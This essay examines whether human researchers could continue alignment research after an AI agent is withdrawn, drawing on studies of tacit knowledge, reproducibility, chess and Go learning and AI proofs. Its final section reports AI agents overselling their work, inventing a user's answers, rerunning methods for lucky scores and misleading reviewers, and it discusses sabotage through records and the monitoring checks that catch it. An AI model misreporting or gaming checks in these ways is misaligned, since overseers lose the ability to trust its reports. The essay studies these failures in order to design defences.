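AI makes it more worthwhile to write know-how down, because it writes quickly and other agents can immediately use the result. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) describes a set of 26 skills that together let an AI agent take a social science project from idea to journal submission. The set includes notes on how 127 published papers open, describe a gap in the literature and state their contribution, which many students have had to learn by imitation. Zhang still thinks that agents struggle with tacit knowledge of a field, and that every stage of research contains some tasks people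 can hand over and some they can't. The paper offers this as a framework and doesn't test it.

Chip designers are more worried. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, point out that many of the reasons for design decisions exist only in engineers' heads. In the past, when an engineer left, colleagues had already learned some of these reasons through code review, mentoring and fixing bugs together. When AI does the work, they argue, the loss becomes "binary", because no improvement in the models can recover what nobody recorded. They want companies to record constraints and assumptions in standard, machine-readable formats.

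Engineers did recover the missing knowledge about Fogbank by experiment, which suggests that "binary" is too strong. But the rest of the argument is convincing. Attendance at OpenAI's office hours has fallen, a small example of colleagues having fewer occasions to learn from each other. A company that loses these occasions needs better records than it used to, even if its work is no harder to describe than before.

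### Reproducing machine-learning papers

Machine learning has more systematic evidence on what people can do with a published paper. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff reported trying to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%) and did better with papers he found easy to read. He was not significantly more or less successful with papers whose authors had released their code.

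Contact with the authors seems to have mattered a lot. Among the papers where Raff emailed the authors for help, he reproduced 85% when they replied and 4% when they didn't. Some of this gap may exist because careful authors both write clearer papers and answer their email. Still, the pattern looks a lot like the laser laboratories phoning each other, and researchers won't be able to ask an AI for help once it has been withdrawn.

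Later tests mostly use AI agents as the readers. For *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI asked agents to reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers without the authors' code. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes and clarified points that the papers left unclear. The best agent averaged 21%. On a subset of three papers, researchers with doctoral-level training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. Some of the missing marks reflect the time limit rather than missing information, so the score does not measure how much the papers left out.

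Current agents are far better than those, but the newer agents in Liu and colleagues' tests still missed more than a third of the marks, even with the richer Agent-Native Research Artifacts. Those tests differ too much from PaperBench for a direct comparison. But on CORE-Bench, where agents always get the code and data, current agents score near the maximum. A project's files therefore seem to preserve a lot that its paper leaves out, whoever the reader is.

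### Does the process trace remove the problem?

Besides a paper and code, AI agents leave process traces that include even steps they would never have thought to mention. The laser builders had no such records. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy without personal contact. By that definition, a process trace is entirely explicit.

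Digital records can also preserve details nobody noticed. Suppose the data-cleaning script in the sycophancy project had a bug that left 300 unfinished conversations in the training data, and these happened to keep the model from becoming stubborn. If the developer saved the exact data, code and software versions, the three people could reproduce the result without knowing about the bug. The Fogbank engineers could have done the same if they had been able to copy the old ingredients along with the impurity.

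The problem would appear a year later, when the team rebuilt the data for a new model with a corrected script and the new model became stubborn. The trace would contain evidence of the cause, but to find it, the team would have to suspect the data cleaning out of thousands of recorded steps. Collins calls this mismatched salience. A difficult experiment has countless details that might matter, and the expert and the learner pay attention to different ones. A longer log is more likely to contain the right detail, but it also gives people more to search through.

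A developer can reduce this problem by having the agent test its own method before it finishes. The agent removes or changes one step at a time and records how much the result changes. If the sycophancy method had 20 steps and each training run took 30 minutes on one GPU, a single run for each step would take ten GPU-hours. Noisy results would need repeated runs, and the agent would miss steps that only matter in combination. But this test takes little compute and can reveal details that unexpectedly affect the result, so the three people would know where to look first.

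The know-how that agents gain from practice is harder to preserve. A trace may show that an agent considered five mixtures of conversations and chose the third, but it may not show why the agent picked those five from hundreds of possible mixtures. That sense of what to try may be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, where nobody can read it directly.

Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ríos-García and colleagues of AI agents doing scientific tasks. The underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around the model for only 1.5%. A developer can leave people the software, prompts and notes, but these may matter less than the model's reasoning ability. This is only indirect evidence about whether written records can carry know-how, because the study measured what makes some agents more successful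 than others, not how much of their skill anyone could write down.

Bisht and colleagues argue that AI scientists lack laboratory know-how and knowledge of failed experiments because models learn mostly from published papers, which leave these out. Searching the literature can't help, because nobody wrote this knowledge down. Their main concern is fields such as chemistry, where experiments are slow, and they accept that AI can work more independently where it gets quick and reliable feedback. Much alignment research falls between these two cases. An agent that can train a small model in half an hour gets many more chances to learn from failure than one that has to wait months for a chemist. It could therefore develop know-how that no human has had, even if it still lacks some that human researchers have.

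The successful handovers between sessions in the mini-paper study may be falsely reassuring, because sessions of one model can get by on brief notes, as two people who trained in the same laboratory can. Collins noticed something similar with the sapphire measurements, where both teams shared the general language and habits of their science. A better test would give the notes to people, or at least to a model from another developer.

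Text can also pass traits between models without people being able to see them. Bisht and colleagues describe an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2026) in which a model picked up another model's tendency after training only on number sequences the other had generated. Nobody could see the tendency in any single sequence. A developer might therefore preserve some of a withdrawn agent's skill by training a new model on the agent's traces. But this wouldn't help people understand the research, and if the developer had withdrawn the agent for being misaligned, the new model might inherit the misalignment.

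People have some advantages over an outsider copying a strange machine. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, explains Collins's view that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a whole community. The community of human alignment researchers would still exist after the AI was withdrawn, and it already knows a lot about how such experiments usually go. The AI's weights may also survive, unlike a retired engineer's memories, and researchers have begun trying to teach people concepts they found inside AI systems. But the community will be less help if the agents have spent a year developing their own methods in a forum that few people read.

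### What people have managed to do with records

Records have usually been enough to check a result, provided they include the code, data and raw outputs. Checking can be slow, as the long gap in the classification proof shows, and a successful rerun can repeat a mistake in the original test.

The evidence is mixed on whether written records are enough to reproduce a result. Written sources alone weren't enough for the TEA laser. Raff reproduced almost two-thirds of the papers he tried without using the authors' code, but he had the authors' help with some of them. AI research that exists entirely as files should be easier to reproduce than either, because the developer can save the exact conditions of the experiment. But the developer has to keep the original model, data and software in working order, and the saved conditions become less useful as soon as anything has to change.

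None of these cases shows people continuing difficult research from records alone. Naur's second group had excellent documentation and still needed the original programmers. The Fogbank team managed without the old experts, but only after long experiments of its own, and its goal was only to reproduce an existing material. The best results so far come from Liu and colleagues' agents, which used records of earlier failures to find good approaches sooner, but these agents were AI systems rather than people.

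A developer should therefore expect that people will have to rediscover some of an AI's know-how before they can continue its research. Good records can make this much faster by showing which experiments to repeat. The three people should probably start by rerunning the agent's best method and a few of its most informative failures, changing one thing at a time, before trying anything on the new model.

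## Can people learn from research that is beyond their own level?

The scientists who struggled to copy the TEA laser were learning from people about as capable as themselves, but anyone who takes over research from an AI may have to learn from a much better researcher. There may be too much material to read, or too many steps for anyone to keep in mind. The work may also depend on concepts that people don't have, which is close to what Carter fears when he compares AI scientists to chess engines.

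Explanation helps most when the problem is the amount of research. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) describes a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. A team could use a reliable summary to choose which ten to read, and several people could divide up the rest. A long argument is harder to shorten, because the step someone leaves out may be the one with the mistake. But a writer can group 5,000 small steps into 20 stages and explain what each stage achieves, and a computer can sometimes check the steps.

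A summary doesn't help much when readers lack a concept, because the summary has to use the concept too. Suppose the agent in the fictional sycophancy project sorted its training conversations by a property it called "latent concession", and this explained much of the agent's success. The three people who inherited the project read its one-page definition, which seems clear. Then they sort 50 conversations themselves and agree with the agent about as often as if they had guessed. They need someone to teach them the concept, and that may take a long time or fail.

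### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The best evidence that such teaching can work comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any person by playing against itself. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters who all hold or have held world championship titles.

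Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero searches through continuations and judges positions with a neural network. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with others it had considered and rated as worse. At each step, they recorded the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. They then looked for a pattern in those numbers that was stronger all along the preferred continuation:

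$$\min_{v} \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity $t$ steps into the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same point in a worse one. The vector $v$ is the candidate concept. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, keeps the concept simple by keeping most entries at zero. The vector can't be all zeros, since that would satisfy every comparison. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

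This produced many candidate concepts, but people already knew some of them, and others applied to only one position. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose a version that agreed with the full program on the best move in less than 20% of the positions that illustrated a concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept counted as teachable only if the student learned more from its positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

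This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues then kept only the concepts that could be reconstructed better using patterns from AlphaZero's games than using patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both tests, so the grandmasters saw only a small, carefully chosen part of what the program had learned.

One surviving idea involves a move that looks wasted. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further out, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could sacrifice its queen a few moves later and come out better. Without the extra bishop move, the sacrifice would lose. A record that gave only the bishop's final square would leave out the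 reason the plan worked.

Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, so they had to work out the concepts from examples. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
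|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The gain matches the table, but the counts above imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. The improvement is therefore less certain than the paper suggests, though probably still more than chance.

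A bigger weakness is that the study describes no control group. The grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves because the puzzles rewarded them, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think such experienced players would be less prone to it because they already look for unusual moves. A better test would show some grandmasters AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, then give everyone the same final puzzles. The study made a comparison like this only with the AI student.

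Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, and it's an encouraging one. They chose top players because they suspected only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn these ideas from examples. Weaker players might need to be taught differently. If alignment research is similar, a developer should have its strongest researchers study the AI's work, even though their time is the most expensive.

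### What Go players needed to see

Go provides much more data than four grandmasters can. The best Go programs are so far ahead of people that their ratings come from playing each other. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, while no person has passed 3,900. By the usual rating formula, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

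People could study AlphaGo's moves from March 2016. But from October 2017, open-source programs such as Leela Zero also showed the estimated chance of winning from any position and how the program would answer other moves. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used these two dates to compare what players learned. They analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move $k$, they calculated

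$$\Delta_k = V(\text{position after the AI's choice}) - V(\text{position after the player's choice})$$

where $V$ is an AI's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the AI's move would leave the player with a 54% chance and the player's own move leaves 50%, the gap is four percentage points. The average was about 3.5. Shin and colleagues found that play improved once the open-source tools were available, but not meaningfully after AlphaGo's moves alone.

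The paper concludes that people learn from seeing an AI's reasoning rather than just its actions. That may be too specific, because the tools also gave players feedback on their own moves and as much practice as they wanted. A win probability also reveals little of the AI's reasoning. Players may have benefited mainly from being able to ask what would have happened if they had played elsewhere.

Access to the tools seems to have mattered. *Computers and chess masters* describes a comparison between Korean players doing military service, who couldn't use them, and peers who could. Only the peers' play improved significantly. The article also reports gains of more than half a percentage point within a year of the first free program, which it dates to early 2017, levelling off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more.

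Players could have achieved this by memorising the moves the program plays most often. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested that explanation in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. About 40% of the moves matched the AI's choice, but the rest showed a similar improvement when analysed separately. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, even though 99% of games no longer follow any known sequence by move 21. Players also responded better after an opponent had departed from the AI's sequence of moves, when memorisation would no longer help.

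Players also got better at playing new moves. Before the AI programs, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it scored only 0.09 points lower. Players clearly did some copying too, since *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise from 2017 in how often people's moves matched an AI's, but memorisation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

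This is encouraging about people's ability to learn, but less so about their ability to resume the research. The players who improved still had the program and could use it to analyze any position. After a withdrawal, people would have the agent's process trace, which is closer to a list of moves. To give them some of what the Go tools offered, the agent would have to try its main alternatives before the withdrawal and save the results. With short training runs, this would take about as little compute as testing each step of a method.

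Go also has a reliable way to tell whether one move is better than another. A benchmark can do this for a training method, but not for a conceptual argument.

### Proofs that people can trust before they understand them

Mathematicians can use Lean to check proofs with too many steps for people to check themselves. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it can check a proof of a million steps without anyone reading it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, because Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

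A proof that Lean has accepted may still teach people nothing. The geometer William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought people were uneasy about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem mainly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and much less because they doubted it.

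Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began leaving the subject, and some advised students not to enter it, although plenty of interesting questions remained. He partly blamed his papers, which were correct but assumed background and insights that few readers shared. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into lectures, notes and teaching people how he thought, and many others went on to work in the area. This is one man's account of his own career, but it's a close parallel to an AI getting far ahead of its field.

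*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how people handled two recent AI proofs. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function all lie on one line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had proved that more than 66% of them do, up from a previous best of about 42%. The model wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics along the way, which would take roughly 1,550 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Mathematicians condensed the argument, reviewers looked for specific gaps, and the proof then passed verification in Lean. A later independent proof reached the same figures by a different method.

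The second proof is much larger. In September, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents produced a 166-page proof that a smooth outside force can make a solution break down in finite time. Formalising the proof and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote that month, mathematicians hadn't finished their independent review, which included confirming that the Lean statement matched the claim.

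In two papers, other researchers had already studied what the construction depends on, accepting it as stated without checking the proof. So people can sometimes continue an AI's work before they finish checking it. This is a reasonable risk in mathematics, since a later check can settle whether the proof holds. The risk would be bigger for alignment researchers, because most of their results come from experiments, which Lean can't check.

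In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, many with Lean proofs. If a mathematician needed two days to read each one properly, the set would take nearly six working years, and no single person would know all the fields. OpenAI had already announced an advisory group of mathematicians, based at the Institute for Advanced Study, to help coordinate the release of the model's results. The release is too recent to show how much people can learn from AI mathematics on this scale. Lean can reduce the number of proofs that need checking by hand, but mathematicians still have to find the ones with ideas worth learning.

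### Asking for explanations and delegating

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a January 2026 trial in which programmers had to learn something well within their ability. Shen ran the trial as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. All 52 participants used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could explain the material at any time or write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

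The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The largest gap was on debugging questions, where people had to work out why code failed. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

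The averages hide large differences within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
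| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then delegated the rest | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69%, slightly above the group without AI, while the 12 in the other three averaged 33%. The two people with the highest scores are especially relevant here because they started with finished code, as a team inheriting an AI's research would. They worked much like the people who had the assistant write everything, except that they then asked it questions about the result.

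Two people are too few to establish much, though, and nobody assigned the participants to these groups. The more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't show that how people used AI caused the difference. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people can use an agent without thinking about what to ask.

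People may also find it hard to practise without AI even when they agree to. In the first pilot study, 35% of participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, after a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The participants were paid online workers, not alignment researchers, but a laboratory that asks its staff to do some research without AI should probably expect some of them to cheat.

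People's work with AI doesn't necessarily show whether they have learned. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a practice site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. Yao points out that people who use AI alongside practice can produce the same work as people who use it instead of practice, while differing in skill. The data are consistent with the idea that this difference shows up in supervised contests that ban AI. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 36.9% said AI had let them do work that used to be beyond their reach. They may well be right, but that doesn't mean they could do it without AI. An AI company that wants to know whether people could take over its alignment research has to test them without the AI.

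Becoming an experienced researcher takes much longer than learning a Python library. People used to gain an experienced researcher's understanding by producing research for years, and Gusev and Bernal Neira know of no tested way to gain it without doing so. Experienced researchers rarely taught judgement directly. Junior researchers learned it by doing small parts of larger projects, and agents now do those parts. Gusev and Bernal Neira also suspect that practising a skill helps people understand it, even when nobody needs to be good at it any more.

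Agents might be able to teach people, but the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, students with unrestricted access to an AI model did better on exercises but worse once they lost access. A tutor that gave hints instead of answers removed this harm, but its students still did no better alone than students who had never had an AI. The Go results are more hopeful, perhaps because professionals already knew enough to ask good questions and had strong reasons to learn. For now, a developer can rely on researchers who trained before agents did most of the work. As those researchers leave, the developer will need to train replacements deliberately, including by giving them research that an agent could do faster.

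### Writing a record that teaches

None of these studies tested a research record written for teaching, but together they suggest what one should contain. Exercises are probably the most useful addition. The agent in the sycophancy project could present a real decision from week three, give the scores for the five mixtures tried by then, and ask the reader to choose the next experiment. The reader would write down a choice and a reason before seeing what the agent did and how it turned out. Such exercises resemble the grandmasters' puzzles and make the record difficult to skim.

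Failed attempts can serve as exercises too. A record usually states why a run failed, for example that the learning rate was too high. In an exercise, the agent would first give the reader the broken run and its logs and let them look for the cause. The AI group in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind in debugging, so this may be the practice that people who delegate research need most.

Simpler cases help people learn concepts they lack. To teach latent concession, the agent could begin with ten pairs of conversations in which the difference is extreme, then gradually make the pairs more alike. It could also include a small version of the whole project, with 200 training conversations and a model that trains in a few minutes, so the three people could change any part and see the effect the same morning.

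The agent should also make predictions about cases it hasn't tried. If it thinks its method works because the model learns to weigh evidence, it should predict that the model will still agree with users who are right. A model that has only learned to resist users will agree with them less often even when they are right. Running this test would have warned the three people before they tried the method on a new model. It would also show them whether the agent's explanation was true, which they need to check because a false explanation can be taught as clearly as a true one.

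Writing 40 such exercises would take an agent little work. If each took half an hour, a person could finish them in 20 hours, compared with about 75 hours to read every mini-paper from one of the usual runs in Chen and colleagues' study. The developer could keep ten exercises back and use them to test both people who had done the other 30 and people who had spent the same time reading the ordinary record. The second group would be the control group that the chess study lacked.

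People should do the exercises while the agent is still available, so that it can answer questions and rewrite any exercises that nobody solves. Even then, people may be unable to learn some concepts. If the three people still can't recognise latent concession after several rewrites, the developer can have the agent look for a method that doesn't depend on it, even if that method scores a few points lower.

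## Can the records be trusted if the AI that wrote them is not?

People can learn from an agent's explanations and exercises only if these are accurate. A developer that withdraws an agent because it seems misaligned has to doubt them, since that agent chose what to record, which failures to mention and what reasons to give. An agent could sabotage the research through a clear, well-organised record, because the people taking over would depend on it. If the developer loses the agent for another reason, such as a new law, the loss doesn't make the record any less reliable. The record may still be less reliable than the developer thinks, because agents that nobody suspects of sabotage also misreport their work.

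A record lacks fidelity if it doesn't truthfully describe the work, and lacks sufficiency if it is truthful but doesn't contain enough for people to continue without its author. Suppose the agent in the fictional sycophancy project states that it deleted 400 training conversations but gives no reason. The three people who inherited the project would know that they had to find the reason by experiment. If the agent had invented a plausible reason, the record would look complete, and they might plan a year of work around that false reason.

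### How often agents misreport their work

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research group Transluce, covers ordinary use of AI agents in software engineering. Transluce had Claude Opus 5 search about 8,600 coding sessions for "overselling". An agent oversells if someone reading only its messages would think the work was more complete or better tested than the session's evidence supports, although the agent could easily have reported it accurately. Overselling occurred in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection, but in 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. Severe cases occurred in 1.8% and 0.1% of sessions, respectively.

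These rates include sessions in which the agent later corrected itself, so they aren't the share of final reports that were false. The two collections also involve different users and tasks, so the gap between their rates is hard to explain.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user and save the answers for other agents to follow. The interview tool was broken and returned a blank answer to all 16 questions. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them in a file and presented a summary of them as the user's decisions. The user noticed because they had never seen the questions. Someone who inherited the file a year later would probably have believed it.

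Omissions are harder to detect than false statements, because a judge has to read the whole session to know that something is missing. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found omissions by running controlled experiments on two systems that carry out research and write papers about it. Both systems sometimes invented their own datasets or used only part of the data they were given, and didn't mention this in the paper.

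Agents that carry out whole research projects seem to misreport much more often than coding assistants. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) used an AI detector to look for 14 kinds of integrity violation in 300 runs. It found at least one in 299 of them, with an average of 13 per run. Misdescribing the work and exaggerating its contribution made up 57.6% of the violations. Because many kinds of violation counted, a run with violations didn't necessarily produce a wrong result. Siow and colleagues also left the test data within the agents' reach and didn't enforce the limits on time and computing, to see which agents would break the rules. When they checked the detector against expert annotations of 60 other runs, 87% of its findings were correct, and it found 83% of the violations that the experts had marked.

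AI agents seem to invent numbers less often than they put real numbers in the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark on which only 21 of 135 agent-written papers had passed an integrity check, and labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. In the sycophancy project, the 9% might be a real score from an earlier version of the model. A misplaced number is better for people taking over than an invented one, because the right number is probably somewhere in the files, but they have to realise they need to look for it.

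Agents can also be right about a result and wrong about its cause. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes agents that reached the correct answer in physics simulations while defending a wrong mechanism. This wouldn't matter to people who only wanted to use the answer, but anyone continuing the research would start from the wrong mechanism.

The closest evidence from alignment research comes from a later scan of the mini-paper study, in which Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent reran an unchanged method to get a lucky score. In ten, it built training data to resemble a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve the method. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

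The 2.4% cheating rate is much lower than the rate of violations that Siow and colleagues found, but cheating is a narrower category, and the monitors had to approve every method before it could be scored. The scan also had access to the agents' reasoning, where some openly discussed their plans. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that was trying would leave less evidence, so we can learn little from the scan about how much a capable, hostile agent could hide.

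### Why human reviewers miss AI errors

In *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent intends any harm. They point out that the research depends on judgements people make unreliably and can't easily check, such as how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a model that will have far more freedom once deployed.

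Human researchers get such judgements wrong too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers would have more trouble finding an AI's errors:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. An agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.
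- Agents share weights and training data, so they may repeat one mistake across many studies.
- Agents produce more research than people can review carefully.
- Some arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

A developer that trains agents to write records people like may get records that are more convincing but no more truthful. The prover-verifier experiments avoided this because every problem had a known answer, which alignment experiments usually lack. AI reviewers could make the problem worse. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, cites audits in which automated reviewers overrated AI-written papers and marked down statements that were critical or pointed out risks. An agent trained to score well with such reviewers would learn to leave out the limitations that people taking over the work most need to know.

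Shared mistakes can make a large body of evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose ten studies all support the same conclusion, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance rises to one in five. The 1,601 methods aren't 1,601 independent pieces of evidence either, because the agents all ran on the same model and built on each other's code.

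Bowkis and colleagues offer arguments and examples rather than measurements, so it's unclear how much worse AI research is than human research in this respect. They also worry that later work, which usually corrects mistakes, could come too late if a company had already deployed a misaligned model. A team that takes over during a pause is in a better position because it can repeat the important experiments before anyone deploys anything.

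An agent's documentation of its own work can show people where to look, but it isn't independent evidence that the work is right. If the agent misunderstood what its scoring program measured, it will probably repeat the misunderstanding in the code, the results and the explanation, so all three will agree.

### What each check can miss

Reviewers need the code and logs as well as the paper. Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor decide whether research contained certain flaws, such as reporting only the experiments that did best on the test data. Its accuracy was 51% with the paper alone and 74% with the code and logs. Current auditors are probably better, but they can't learn about a deleted conversation from a paper that doesn't mention it.

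Logs are most useful if the agent can't edit them. Transluce found agents writing execution log entries that only other, independent agents were allowed to write. The developer should therefore have separate software record each command, file change and score. When an agent is under suspicion, people should start with these parts of the record.

Comparing the write-up with the code and logs can reveal an unreported step, such as the deletion of the 400 conversations, but not a mistake that appears in both places. A program that only checks whether a number in the write-up appears somewhere in the files accepts 87–95% of the misplaced numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data. They built a stricter checker that also tests whether the surrounding text points to the right experiment. Of the 85 claims it certified, human annotators could trace 78 to their source. But it certified only about a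 quarter of all claims, and most of the others were traceable too, so a person needs to review a claim that fails this check before it is treated as false.

The mini-paper rule freezes claims before the results are in, but an agent can still make a false claim at the start or rerun a method until it gets a good result by chance. Rerunning was the most common form of cheating in that study, and people need a complete count of the runs to catch it.

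Rerunning an experiment can reveal that a score was invented. It can also reveal that a score was lucky, but only if the team changes the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. With the original seed, the rerun may produce the same lucky score. No number of reruns can reveal that the scoring program is broken.

A formal proof rules out invalid steps in a mathematical argument, but it can't establish that the argument's assumptions hold for a real language model. In alignment research, people often disagree about whether they do.

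The most demanding check is to have an independent team rebuild the method from the document alone. This tests whether the document is sufficient, and can reveal missing steps as well as bugs in the original code. But a failed attempt is hard to interpret. On *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning papers, the strongest agent overall reproduced 41% of papers when it had the code, data and trained weights, and 12% of papers released without code. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers leave out details such as the default settings of standard software and habits that a field takes for granted. So most failed attempts probably reflect missing details or a weak reader rather than dishonesty.

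Social science looks more promising. The agents in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) recovered a large share of published results from the text and data alone. The paper recommends treating the code as the authoritative record of what researchers did and the text as the explanation of why, then checking that the two agree. This is sensible for AI research too, although it doesn't check whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

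| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the text to the code and files | Steps or numbers that the write-up misdescribes | A mistake that appears in both, or an invented reason |
| Freezing claims before results | Explanations changed to fit the score | Repeated runs in search of a lucky score, or a claim that was false from the start |
| Rerunning with new seeds | Invented or lucky scores | A broken test, or test questions in the training data |
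| Formal proof | Invalid steps in a mathematical argument | Assumptions that don't hold for real models |
| Rebuilding from the document alone | Bugs in the original code and missing steps | A flawed test or assumption that the document passes on |

None of these checks can confirm that the reason an agent gave was its real reason. The three people don't need to know whether it was, as long as they treat the reason as a hypothesis and test what it predicts. An agent's explanation might be right or wrong whether or not the agent is trusted.

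The checks should also start before a withdrawal, while the agent can still correct its work. When Siow and colleagues had a second agent monitor research as it happened and point out violations, the average number left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4. That helps, but anyone taking over one of those projects would still have had about nine violations to find.

### Checking a random sample

A team that inherits 1,601 records can't check them all thoroughly, so it might check some at random. If $m$ of $N$ records are misleading and the team checks $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one misleading record is

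$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The chance that a random check misses every misleading record is the number of ways to pick only honest records, divided by the number of ways to pick the same number of records from the whole set. Suppose 5% of the 1,601 records, or about 80, are misleading. If the team checks 59, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. On average it will find about three, leaving about 77 unidentified.

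If only three of the 1,601 records are misleading, the same 59 checks have about an 11% chance of finding one. To raise that to 95%, the team would have to check about 1,010 records. The 59 checks would have had about a 26% chance of finding one of the eight methods whose agents actually tried to mislead the reviewer.

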